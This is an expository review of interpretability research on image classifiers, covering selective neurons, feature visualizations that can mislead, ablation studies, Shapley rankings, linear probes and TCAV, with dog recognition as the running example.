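By an earlier convention, a neuron is an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 pictures that activate it most strongly show the same kind of object. One neuron meets this standard for Monarch butterflies, which appear in 59 of its 60 pictures. But those are only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch pictures, and 72 of the Monarch pictures do not activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues report that when the activation threshold is low enough to include most of the Monarchs, over 99 per cent of the pictures above it show something else.

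They also looked for grandmother cells, neurons that respond more strongly to every picture of one class than to any picture of another class, and found none. The closest was another Monarch neuron, which responded more strongly to 8 per cent of the Monarch pictures than to any picture of another class.

The false alarms occur partly because Monarchs are rare, appearing in only about one picture in 580. If a neuron responds to 90 per cent of the Monarchs and 8 per cent of everything else, its informedness is 0.82, but about 98 per cent of the pictures above its threshold are still false alarms. For a dog neuron with the same two rates, the figure would be about 39 per cent, because dogs make up about 12 per cent of ImageNet. That is too high for the neuron to identify dogs by itself, but its output would still be useful evidence for later layers.

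These measures also work poorly for dogs, because most of them test one ImageNet label at a time and there is no label for dogs in general. If a neuron responds equally to all breeds, its 60 top pictures will be spread over dozens of labels and its precision will be low. The spread also lowers the class selectivity index of Rafegas and colleagues, which is (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of top pictures and M is the number of labels needed to account for most of the activation. If N is 100 and M is 40 breeds, the index is 60/99, or 0.61, even if every picture shows a dog.

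Neuron 183 in AlexNet's conv5 layer may respond to dogs. Gale and colleagues showed people 100 synthetic images generated to activate the neuron, and the participants labeled them "dogs". The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever. However, "monitor" had the highest class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which compares a neuron's mean activation for one class with its mean activation for all other classes.

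The team avoided the problem for buses by merging ImageNet's three bus labels. Network Dissection had identified 25 neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 as bus detectors. The one with the highest IoU had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and the highest count among the 25 was 58. All 25 responded more strongly to buses than to other things on average, so they carry some information about buses. The team did not repeat this test with the dog labels merged.

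In a larger experiment, people looked at synthetic pictures for 3,299 neurons and said whether they showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for 59 per cent of the output neurons, but for only about 4 per cent of conv5 neurons.

Olah and colleagues are more optimistic. After thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, they believe that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. The two groups are partly answering different questions. Gale and colleagues ask whether a neuron picks out a class of objects, and told their viewers to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. Olah and colleagues ask whether what excites the neuron can be described reasonably simply, and they would accept "dog-fur texture" as an answer. Neuron 143 of mixed4a therefore meets their standard but not that of Gale and colleagues.

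But the optimistic view also goes beyond what Olah's group had established. The group estimated that it understood less than a third of the neurons well. It had covered around 80 per cent of those in the early layers, so most of the unexplained neurons were in the later layers, where the network combines parts into animals.

### Visualizations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenged feature visualization by building networks in which the synthetic pictures are unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs. They began with two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for donuts, and added a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic pictures. The classifier's output silences one of two intermediate neurons by pushing that neuron's sum below zero before ReLU. A new neuron then passes on the feather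 signal for photographs and the donut signal for synthetic pictures. Visualizing this new neuron produces a donut, although it responds only to feathers in photographs.

When the team did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a different method, they made all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without reducing accuracy.

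Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that Olah's group studied, so the team ran a second test on an unaltered copy. For each label, they computed a synthetic picture that excites the label's output neuron, then checked whether it activated the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs with that label do. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the middle of the network, the neurons' response to a synthetic cat was therefore no closer to their response to photographs of cats than to their response to photographs of pizza.

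This is a serious problem for pictures of whole classes. It is less clear what it means for 4b:409, because the team tested only the last layer and this neuron is halfway through the network. Its picture passes through fewer layers before reaching the neuron, so there are fewer places where the network could process it differently from a natural image.

The paper also proves that knowing which pictures excite a neuron most and least, and the activation for each, does not guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. There is always another possible neuron that has the same two pictures and activations but behaves very differently on other pictures. This remains true even if one knows that the neuron belongs to a trained neural network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods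 to confirm them.

### How well people can predict a neuron

The proof concerns guarantees, and a method without them may still work well on real networks. Borowski (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied pictures that excite a neuron, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. With synthetic pictures as a guide, they were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ordinary photographs, they were more accurate, faster and more confident.

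Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 neurons from nine networks. The largest network had 13 times as many weights as InceptionV1, and some had been trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. For each neuron, participants saw nine pictures that excite it strongly and nine that excite it weakly. When these pictures were photographs, people scored around 80 per cent for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than InceptionV1, and the most modern ones were slightly harder.

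The team made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the neuron's range. For two versions of ResNet-50, they repeated it with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. In a collection the size of ImageNet's training set, nearly 13,000 pictures would still activate the neuron more strongly than a photograph at that percentile. Yet scores fell sharply, and they dropped almost to chance when synthetic pictures were the guide. Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations. Such peaks would have suggested that a neuron responds to different things at different strengths, which would make the harder test unfair.

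People can learn to recognise what activates a neuron most strongly without understanding how it usually behaves. A name like "dog-head neuron" is usually based on the neuron's strongest activations, but later layers receive weaker ones most of the time.

### Checking written descriptions

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's neurons on people would cost about 25,000 dollars, so many researchers let programs describe neurons in words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 ways of checking such descriptions into one framework and tests whether each can detect errors in the concept's labels, such as missing or extra ones. Many common methods fail, including those that check a description only on the pictures that activate the neuron most. For example, if a neuron responds only to dogs' heads, the description "animal" fits all of its top pictures, and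 the mistake shows up only on pictures of cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive. Comparing a neuron's mean activation on pictures with and without the concept, which CCMAS does in a different form, also fails when used alone.

Even a sound measure needs enough pictures. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat describing a neuron as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits a human concept, and here a program searches for a concept that fits a neuron. This let them adapt standard results on how far a score from a sample can be from the true value. For an IoU that counts whole pictures, the margin of error is

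√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

where k is the number of candidate concepts, δ is the accepted risk of error, and n is the number of pictures on which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,000 candidates, a risk of 5 per cent and 500 such pictures, the margin is about 0.10. Network Dissection counts pixels, so the formula does not apply to it directly, but a margin of this size shows how little a score just above 0.04 might mean. Rare concepts are particularly difficult. In simulations with a concept present in one picture in a thousand, some popular measures needed far more pictures than others to give a reliable score.

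Yan and colleagues also tested whether descriptions stay the same when the pictures change, by describing neurons of ResNet-50 anew on each of 100 random resamples of a picture collection. Network Dissection gave more consistent descriptions than CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons with words and sometimes produced odd ones such as "bibliographic". But a consistent description isn't necessarily correct. If the list of candidates has no entry for dogs' heads, a program may label a neuron that responds to them "dog" in all 100 resamples.

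Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, return to pictures and try to avoid the weaknesses of both kinds. They argue that a set of top photographs can change a lot when the cutoff moves slightly, while optimised pictures are so extreme that they no longer resemble anything natural. Their alternative draws pictures with a probability proportional to

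p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where p(x) is how likely the picture is as a natural photograph, a(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at 0.5, a picture with an activation of 10 gets 20 times the weight of an equally natural one with an activation of 4. A diffusion model supplies p(x).

Four people and two AI models rated how clearly the pictures for each of 100 features in a recent vision network shared a theme, without knowing which method had produced the pictures. These features were directions found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, not single neurons. On a scale from 1 to 4, the human raters gave the new method 2.92 and two earlier methods 1.92 and 1.95. The ratings do not show that people could predict the activations, and the raters did not compare the new pictures with ordinary photographs, which had helped people most in the earlier tests.

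## What happens when neurons are removed

A neuron that responds strongly to dogs may still have little effect on the network's answer, because later layers may give its output almost no weight. To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers switch it off and measure how much worse the network performs, a method called ablation. Ablation can show whether a neuron affects the answer, which studying the photographs that excite it cannot. However, the first large ablation studies seemed to contradict each other.

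### How to switch off a neuron

To remove a neuron, experimenters usually hold its activation at a fixed value at every position in every picture. They leave the other neurons as they are, do not retrain the network, and compare its accuracy with that of the intact network.

The most common fixed value is zero, which a neuron followed by ReLU outputs when it detects nothing. Some researchers use the neuron's mean activation instead, to keep the next layer's total input at its usual level. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on dogs and 0 on everything else, and one picture in ten shows a dog, so its mean is 1. Setting it to 0 removes the signal from the dog pictures and changes nothing else. Setting it to 1 removes most of that signal but also adds a faint false signal to all the other pictures. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions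 for generalization*, found that setting neurons to their means damaged a convolutional network more than setting them to zero.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, distinguish two ways that removing a neuron can damage a network. The network loses the information the neuron carried, and the value that replaces it can disrupt later layers if it is unusual. They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in a vision transformer. Accuracy fell from 80.3 per cent to about 48 per cent when they used zero, each neuron's mean or its most common value, and to 39 per cent when they used activations produced by random pixels. Most of these neurons vary around zero, so the three constants are nearly the same. For a neuron that does not, zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out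 for language models.

An experimenter can remove a single neuron, or use cumulative ablation, which means removing more and more neurons until the network fails. Removing a single neuron shows what the network loses while all the others still work. If another neuron carries the same information, the network may lose almost nothing.

### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the most important. They scored each neuron with essentially the same formula as CCMAS, using the class that excites that neuron most. The score is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes. A neuron that responded equally to all 118 dog breeds and to nothing else would score 0.79.

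They then removed neurons one at a time from three networks and compared each neuron's selectivity score with the resulting increase in the loss. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to increase the loss less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were again no more important than the others.

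The team also found that networks depend less on particular neurons when they have learned general patterns. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy as more neurons were removed than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) later reported that removing such neurons from AlexNet even improved its classification.

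### What the average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but measured accuracy for each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, they removed a neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

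These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. If every class has the same number of test pictures, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. If accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes falls from 100 to 50 per cent and the others stay the same, the average falls by 50/1,000, or 0.05 points. With 365 classes, the same loss lowers it by 0.14 points. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms together lower the average by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.10 points, which is half of the bed neuron's total effect. Some classes also improve slightly when a neuron is removed, which offsets some of the losses in the average.

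Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest accuracy loss in any one class well. For over half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Picking the worst-hit class out of hundreds exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of neurons, and the worst losses were smaller than when they removed single neurons. Chance alone doesn't explain that difference, so single neurons are more specialised than random mixtures.

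Selectivity is worse at predicting which class will be harmed most by removing a neuron. A simple classifier that used each neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes predicted this class correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for guessing. Still, the class that a neuron seems to detect is often not the one that depends on it most.

### The neurons a class depends on

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* went further and removed groups of neurons from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of places. For each class, the experimenters ranked the layer's 512 neurons by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. They ranked the neurons using training pictures and ran the final test on other pictures, which avoids the exaggeration described above. In the ski resort test, the network had to tell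 ski resorts from all other scenes, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

The four most important neurons for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the score from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. The table shows the results of removing larger groups.

| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
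| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Without the 20 neurons, the network can barely recognise ski resorts, and with only those 20 left in this layer, it does almost as well as before. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 neurons left a score of 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So in this layer, the evidence for a class is spread over more than one neuron but far fewer than all 512.

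Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, searched for important neurons throughout Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1 that has 17,216 neurons before its logits. Removing 20 random neurons did not change accuracy. Removing the ten they ranked highest cut it from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Many of the important neurons were in early layers, where they respond to simple things such as stripes or the difference between black and white. Removing these neurons would stop the network from recognising dogs, even though they aren't specific to dogs.

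To find neurons that matter for only one label, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of neurons that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of four labels, removing about 40 of the remaining neurons severely damaged recognition of that label but left overall accuracy intact. One of the important neurons for "zebra" responds to diagonal stripes. One for "dumbbell" responds to people with visible arms, since people often appear in photographs of dumbbells. Removing neurons can thus confirm that a network uses evidence that isn't part of the object.

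### Why removing one neuron may show nothing

Suppose a network has only two labels, "dog" and "cat". Three neurons each add 2 to the logit for "dog", making it 6, and the logit for "cat" is 3, so the probability of "dog" is 95 per cent. If one of the neurons is removed, the dog logit falls to 4 and the probability to 73 per cent, but the answer is still "dog". If two are removed, the dog logit falls to 2 and the probability to 27 per cent, and the answer changes to "cat". Someone who removed the neurons one at a time and recorded only the labels would conclude that none of them mattered.

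Neurons can also be true copies of each other, so that a second one adds nothing while the first is working. Ghorbani and Zou's ranking takes this into account by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

Here the neurons join the network one by one in some order, S is the set that joined before neuron i, and V is the accuracy. Suppose the network has two copies of a neuron, and accuracy is 90 per cent with either or both of them and 50 per cent with neither. Removing one copy leaves accuracy at 90 per cent, so ordinary ablation gives both a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever copy joins first adds 40 points and the other adds none. Each joins first in half the orders, so each gets an average of 20. A network with thousands of neurons has too many orders to try, so Ghorbani and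 Zou estimated the values from random samples.

Training affects how redundant neurons are. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random neurons during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can compensate by storing the same information in several neurons. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one neuron there did much less damage to the class it affected most. Network Dissection also matched fewer of the layer's neurons with concepts. Such a layer could therefore carry evidence of dogs even if it had no clear dog neuron.

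### Training without selective neurons

Ablation shows what happens to a network that developed with the missing neuron in place. It does not show whether the network had to develop such a neuron. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training itself. They used

loss = usual loss − α · (average selectivity of the neurons)

With a negative α, selective neurons increase the loss, so training discourages them. The penalty did not apply to the output layer, which has to be selective.

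They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was as accurate as one trained normally. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25 per cent when the reward was strong.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10, where "dog" is one of the ten classes. Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20, from 0.22 to roughly 0.01, and accuracy fell by only about 2 points. At 0.01, a typical neuron's mean activation is only about 2 per cent higher for the class that activates it most than for the rest. If all the lost accuracy had been on dogs, and no other class had improved, accuracy on dogs would have dropped by about 20 points. So the network could almost certainly still recognise most dogs,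 even though hardly any of its neurons responded clearly more strongly to dogs than to other classes.

The penalty applied only to single neurons, so selectivity might have shifted to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity stayed about the same. So near the output, information about the class was still easy to extract from several neurons together.

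This shows that selective neurons are unnecessary, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the importance of these neurons depends on the layer. They removed neurons cumulatively from ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons at random in the first three of the network's four modules, but more damage in the last. Morcos and colleagues had found no link between selectivity and importance in late layers, but they had removed neurons one at a time, so redundancy among neurons may have hidden a link.

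Ranadive and colleagues also suggest why the earlier modules contain selective neurons. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training pictures and then fell in these modules. Penalising selectivity there from the start made the final network less accurate, but penalising it only after the first pass made almost no difference. Many of the selective neurons in the middle of a finished network may therefore be left over from early training.

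### Ablation studies from 2026

Chen, Yin and colleagues removed individual weights instead of whole neurons in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026). They compared the largest tenth of the weights with the tenth whose removal lowered accuracy most. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. Removing one weight will often change few answers or none, so noise in the ranking may explain part of the mismatch. Still, someone trying to read a network can't assume that its largest weights matter most for accuracy.

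*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a group of neurons with a much clearer role, in a model where neurons that prefer the same category form clusters, as they do in the brain. Suppressing the 10 per cent of neurons most selective for faces impaired the model's recognition of faces, and artificially activating the face region biased it towards perceiving a face. Activation is a useful complement to removal, because backup neurons cannot compensate for it. But ordinary classifiers do not cluster their neurons in this way, so the result may not apply to them.

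### What a test for dogs would need

The experiments on ImageNet classifiers measured overall accuracy or accuracy on single labels, and neither shows whether a network can still recognise dogs in general. In the earlier example, the logits were 4 for "Siberian husky", 3 for "Eskimo dog" and 0 for "laptop". If removing a neuron lowers the husky logit to 2, the network's answer changes to "Eskimo dog", which is a failure in a test on single labels. But the combined probability of the two breeds falls only from 99 to 96 per cent, so the network still recognises a dog even though it now chooses a different breed.

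Testing a neuron such as 4b:409 would therefore require adding up the probabilities of all 118 breeds and measuring how much its removal harms recognition of other animals and objects. *HINT* (2022), a method for finding the neurons responsible for a concept, identified several neurons that contribute to "mammal", one of which also contributes to "bird" and "car". Removing that neuron might well make dogs harder to recognise, but that would not be enough to call it a dog neuron.

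Redundancy is harder to deal with, because other neurons in InceptionV1 also respond to dogs' heads. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) suggests comparing the effect of removing single neurons with that of removing a direction that combines several of them. For dogs, this would mean finding the combination of neurons that best indicates a dog and setting the activation along that direction to zero. If that did more damage than removing any single neuron, it would be evidence that the network relies on the combination.

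## Reading the dog from combinations of neurons

A layer can hold clear evidence of a dog even if none of its neurons responds only to dogs. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 on dogs and cats and 0 on horses, and another has 4 on dogs and horses and 0 on cats. Neither neuron separates dogs from both cats and horses. But adding the two activations and subtracting 6 gives 2 for dogs and −2 for cats and horses. The weights (1, 1) in this sum define a direction in the layer that detects dogs better than either neuron alone.

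In a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody can find such weights by hand. Researchers instead fit a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as its input:

probability of "dog" = σ(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

The a's are the activations, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. In the example above, a sum of 2 becomes 88 per cent and a sum of −2 becomes 12 per cent. Fitting adjusts the w's and b, but not the network's own weights, until the probe classifies most of a set of labelled pictures correctly.

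### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the pictures that activated single neurons most strongly with those that had the highest readings along random directions. They did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet. The pictures for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron, whereas they should have been a jumble if meaning belonged to single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole.

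This conclusion rested on looking at the few pictures that each direction responded to most strongly. A random direction that gives a dog neuron a large weight may well respond most strongly to pictures of dogs, whatever else it responds to. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* instead counted the distinct concepts that directions matched. In an AlexNet trained on places, 256 random directions at right angles to one another matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the 256 neurons they replaced.

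However, the swap destroys no information, because any weighted sum of the old neurons is also a weighted sum of the new directions. A probe would therefore work equally well on either version of the layer. When the experimenters retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with the random directions and 51.9 per cent with the original neurons. So Szegedy and colleagues were right that the whole layer holds the information, but wrong that neurons are no easier to interpret than random mixtures.

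### How many neurons a concept needs

In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi measured how much better a fitted combination of neurons performs than the best single neuron. They used the Broden pictures and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The first task was to mark the pixels that belong to a concept, for 682 concepts, and the second was to decide whether a picture contains a concept, for 1,189 concepts.

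For the first task they treated each neuron as a switch, which is on wherever its activation is in its top 0.5 per cent. The prediction at each position is

M = σ( w₁·[a₁ > T₁] + w₂·[a₂ > T₂] + … )

where T is a neuron's threshold and each bracket is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. Giving one neuron all the weight brings back the method of Network Dissection, so the two approaches are easy to compare. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best neuron and fitted the weights on one set of pictures, then scored both on another. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best neuron.

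| AlexNet layer | Marking pixels | Recognising pictures |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| conv2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| conv3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| conv4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| conv5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

Most of the exceptions probably come from having too few labelled pictures. A probe with 256 weights and 20 examples can easily fit chance patterns, and 103 of the 133 failures at recognising pictures in conv5 involved concepts with 20 or fewer positive examples. The table also counts narrow wins and ties, so the size of the improvement is more informative. Combinations scored about two to four times as high as single neurons across several networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without labels.

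To find out how many neurons a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only those with the largest weights and fitted the weights again. In conv5, performance at marking pixels peaked at 8 neurons for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Recognising pictures took more neurons, and most kinds of concept stopped improving at around 50. Later researchers have treated 16 as the standard number for objects, as in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023). That number is an average over many objects, so it may not be the best one for dogs. Still, 16 of 256 neurons is a similar share to the 20 of 512 that a type of scene depended on in the ablation experiments. In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) also found that the on-off states of about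 9 to 15 neurons were enough to pick out groups of similar pictures without concept labels.

On many dog pictures, the best single neuron never passed its threshold, so it marked nothing. But the combination of neurons produced sensible outlines even for pictures where its score was near its lowest.

The fitted weights also show which concepts rely on similar neurons. Fong and Vedaldi compared the concepts' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the pixel task, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). In the picture task, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65), probably because a picture that contains a paw usually contains the rest of the animal. The direction for "dog" therefore depends partly on the task the probe is trained to do.

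### Concept activation vectors

A probe for floppy ears finds a direction, but it does not show whether the logit for "beagle" depends on that direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to test this, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors):

1. Collect pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. In one experiment, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
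2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by their activations in one layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector v.
3. For each picture with a given label, calculate how fast the label's logit rises as the activations move along v.
4. Report the share of pictures for which it rises. This is the TCAV score.

The calculation in step 3 is

S = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

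where g is the derivative of the logit with respect to each activation. If g is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The result is positive, so the picture counts towards the score.

Even a set of unrelated pictures gives some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the fitting, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if its average score differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. In layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, "dotted" at first scored high for zebras but failed this test.

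The surviving results for InceptionV1 mostly make sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and the Siberian husky for dogsleds. The husky result shows that evidence of a dog can support a label for something other than a dog.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then removed the captions to estimate how much each network relied on them. The networks relied mainly on the image for cabs, but the balance between image and caption varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

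The score counts only whether S is positive, so a concept that raises the logit by a negligible amount on every picture still scores a perfect 1. The derivative also describes only very small steps. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that larger changes to a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off, and then the derivative no longer applies.

### How parts add up to breeds

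The final layer of InceptionV1 works like a thousand probes, computing one weighted sum per label. Training fitted these weights together with the rest of the network, so the network certainly uses the directions they define.

Neurons in earlier layers detect parts of dogs and affect the logits. Google's announcement of research on InceptionV1, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), describes how detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Olah (2018), in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, adds that floppy-ear detectors in the middle of the network affect whether it classifies an image as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". Several layers lie between these neurons and the logits, so their effect can differ from picture to picture.

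This simplified example uses invented weights to show the arithmetic. Suppose the picture shows a beagle on a striped blanket, and the final layer receives only three features.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "beagle" | Weight for "basset" | Weight for "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stripes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| **Logit** | | **3.0** | **2.8** | **3.2** |

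If these are the only labels, softmax gives "tabby cat" 40 per cent, "beagle" 33 and "basset" 27. The top label is wrong only because the 60 per cent that goes to dogs is split between two breeds.

The combined evidence for "dog" is the log-sum-exp of the breed logits:

dog score = ln(e^3.0 + e^2.8) ≈ 3.6

This single number can replace the two breed logits without changing the cat's probability. It is higher than either breed logit and higher than the cat's logit of 3.2. Averaging the two breed logits instead would give 2.9, so the cat would score higher than the dog.

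With 118 breeds the effect is much larger. If all the breeds have the same logit, the dog score exceeds it by ln 118, or about 4.8. "Dog" and "tabby cat" could then be equally likely, at 50 per cent each, while every breed had only 0.4 per cent. Someone who looked only at the highest logit would wrongly conclude that the classifier had confidently identified a cat.

Under this formula, a general dog feature that added 1 to every breed's logit in the final layer would raise the dog score by exactly 1 and leave the relative chances of the breeds unchanged. In the example, the dogs' share would grow from 60 to 80 per cent. A feature that helps only one breed raises the dog score less, by an amount that depends on how likely that breed already is. So "dog" has no fixed direction at the output. The direction that raises the dog score fastest is close to the weights for "beagle" on a picture of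 a beagle, and close to the weights for "Siberian husky" on a picture of a husky.

### Dogs before breeds

There is good evidence that networks learn to tell broad groups apart before they learn the individual labels. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues recorded which labels AlexNet confused during training in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017). After one epoch (a full pass through the training pictures), most errors were already between labels in the same large group, such as natural objects or artifacts. The finished network could tell dogs from other things but often confused one breed with another.

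Broad groups are also easier to guess, so this pattern needs a control. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) compared real groups with random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy in 6 epochs when the groups were animals, artifacts and everything else, and in 64 epochs when the groups were random.

They also repeated the test on animal pictures alone. With three groups, the network needed 12 epochs, compared with 96 for random groups. One of the three groups was "domestic animals", with 123 labels. That number fits the 118 dog breeds plus ImageNet's five domestic cats, so this is close to a test of dogs against other animals. With 18 narrower groups, including "terrier", the network needed 48 epochs.

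Both teams counted a picture as correct if the top label fell in the right group. By this measure, the picture of the beagle on the striped blanket counts as an error in a test of dogs against cats. Adding up the probabilities in each group might show dogs separating from cats even earlier.

It is less clear whether the same order holds from layer to layer. Alsallakh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to each layer and found that early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output did. In ResNet-50, Malashin and colleagues instead found that probes on later layers were clearly better for both broad groups and single labels. Kim and colleagues similarly found, using concept vectors, that objects became easier to read in later layers, although colours were easy to read at every layer.

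Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, studied the layers of ResNet-152 without fitting probes. They ran 90,000 pictures from 300 ImageNet labels through the network and found each picture's 30 nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar activations. At layer 142, only about 3 of the 30 neighbours shared the picture's label. Some ten layers later, about 22 did. Broader clusters formed earlier. The pictures formed a single cluster at layer 34 and two large ones by layer 97. The later clusters appeared in an order that mirrored WordNet's hierarchy.

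These results are compatible if broad groups start to separate in earlier layers and keep separating until the last layer. None of these layer-by-layer tests includes a separate result for dogs, so they do not show which layer first distinguishes dogs from other animals.

### What a successful probe proves

If a probe can pick out dogs from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about dogs. This is a weak result by itself, because the pixels contain that information too, and a powerful enough probe could detect dogs from them, as an image classifier does. This is one reason to keep probes simple. If a linear probe succeeds, the network has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

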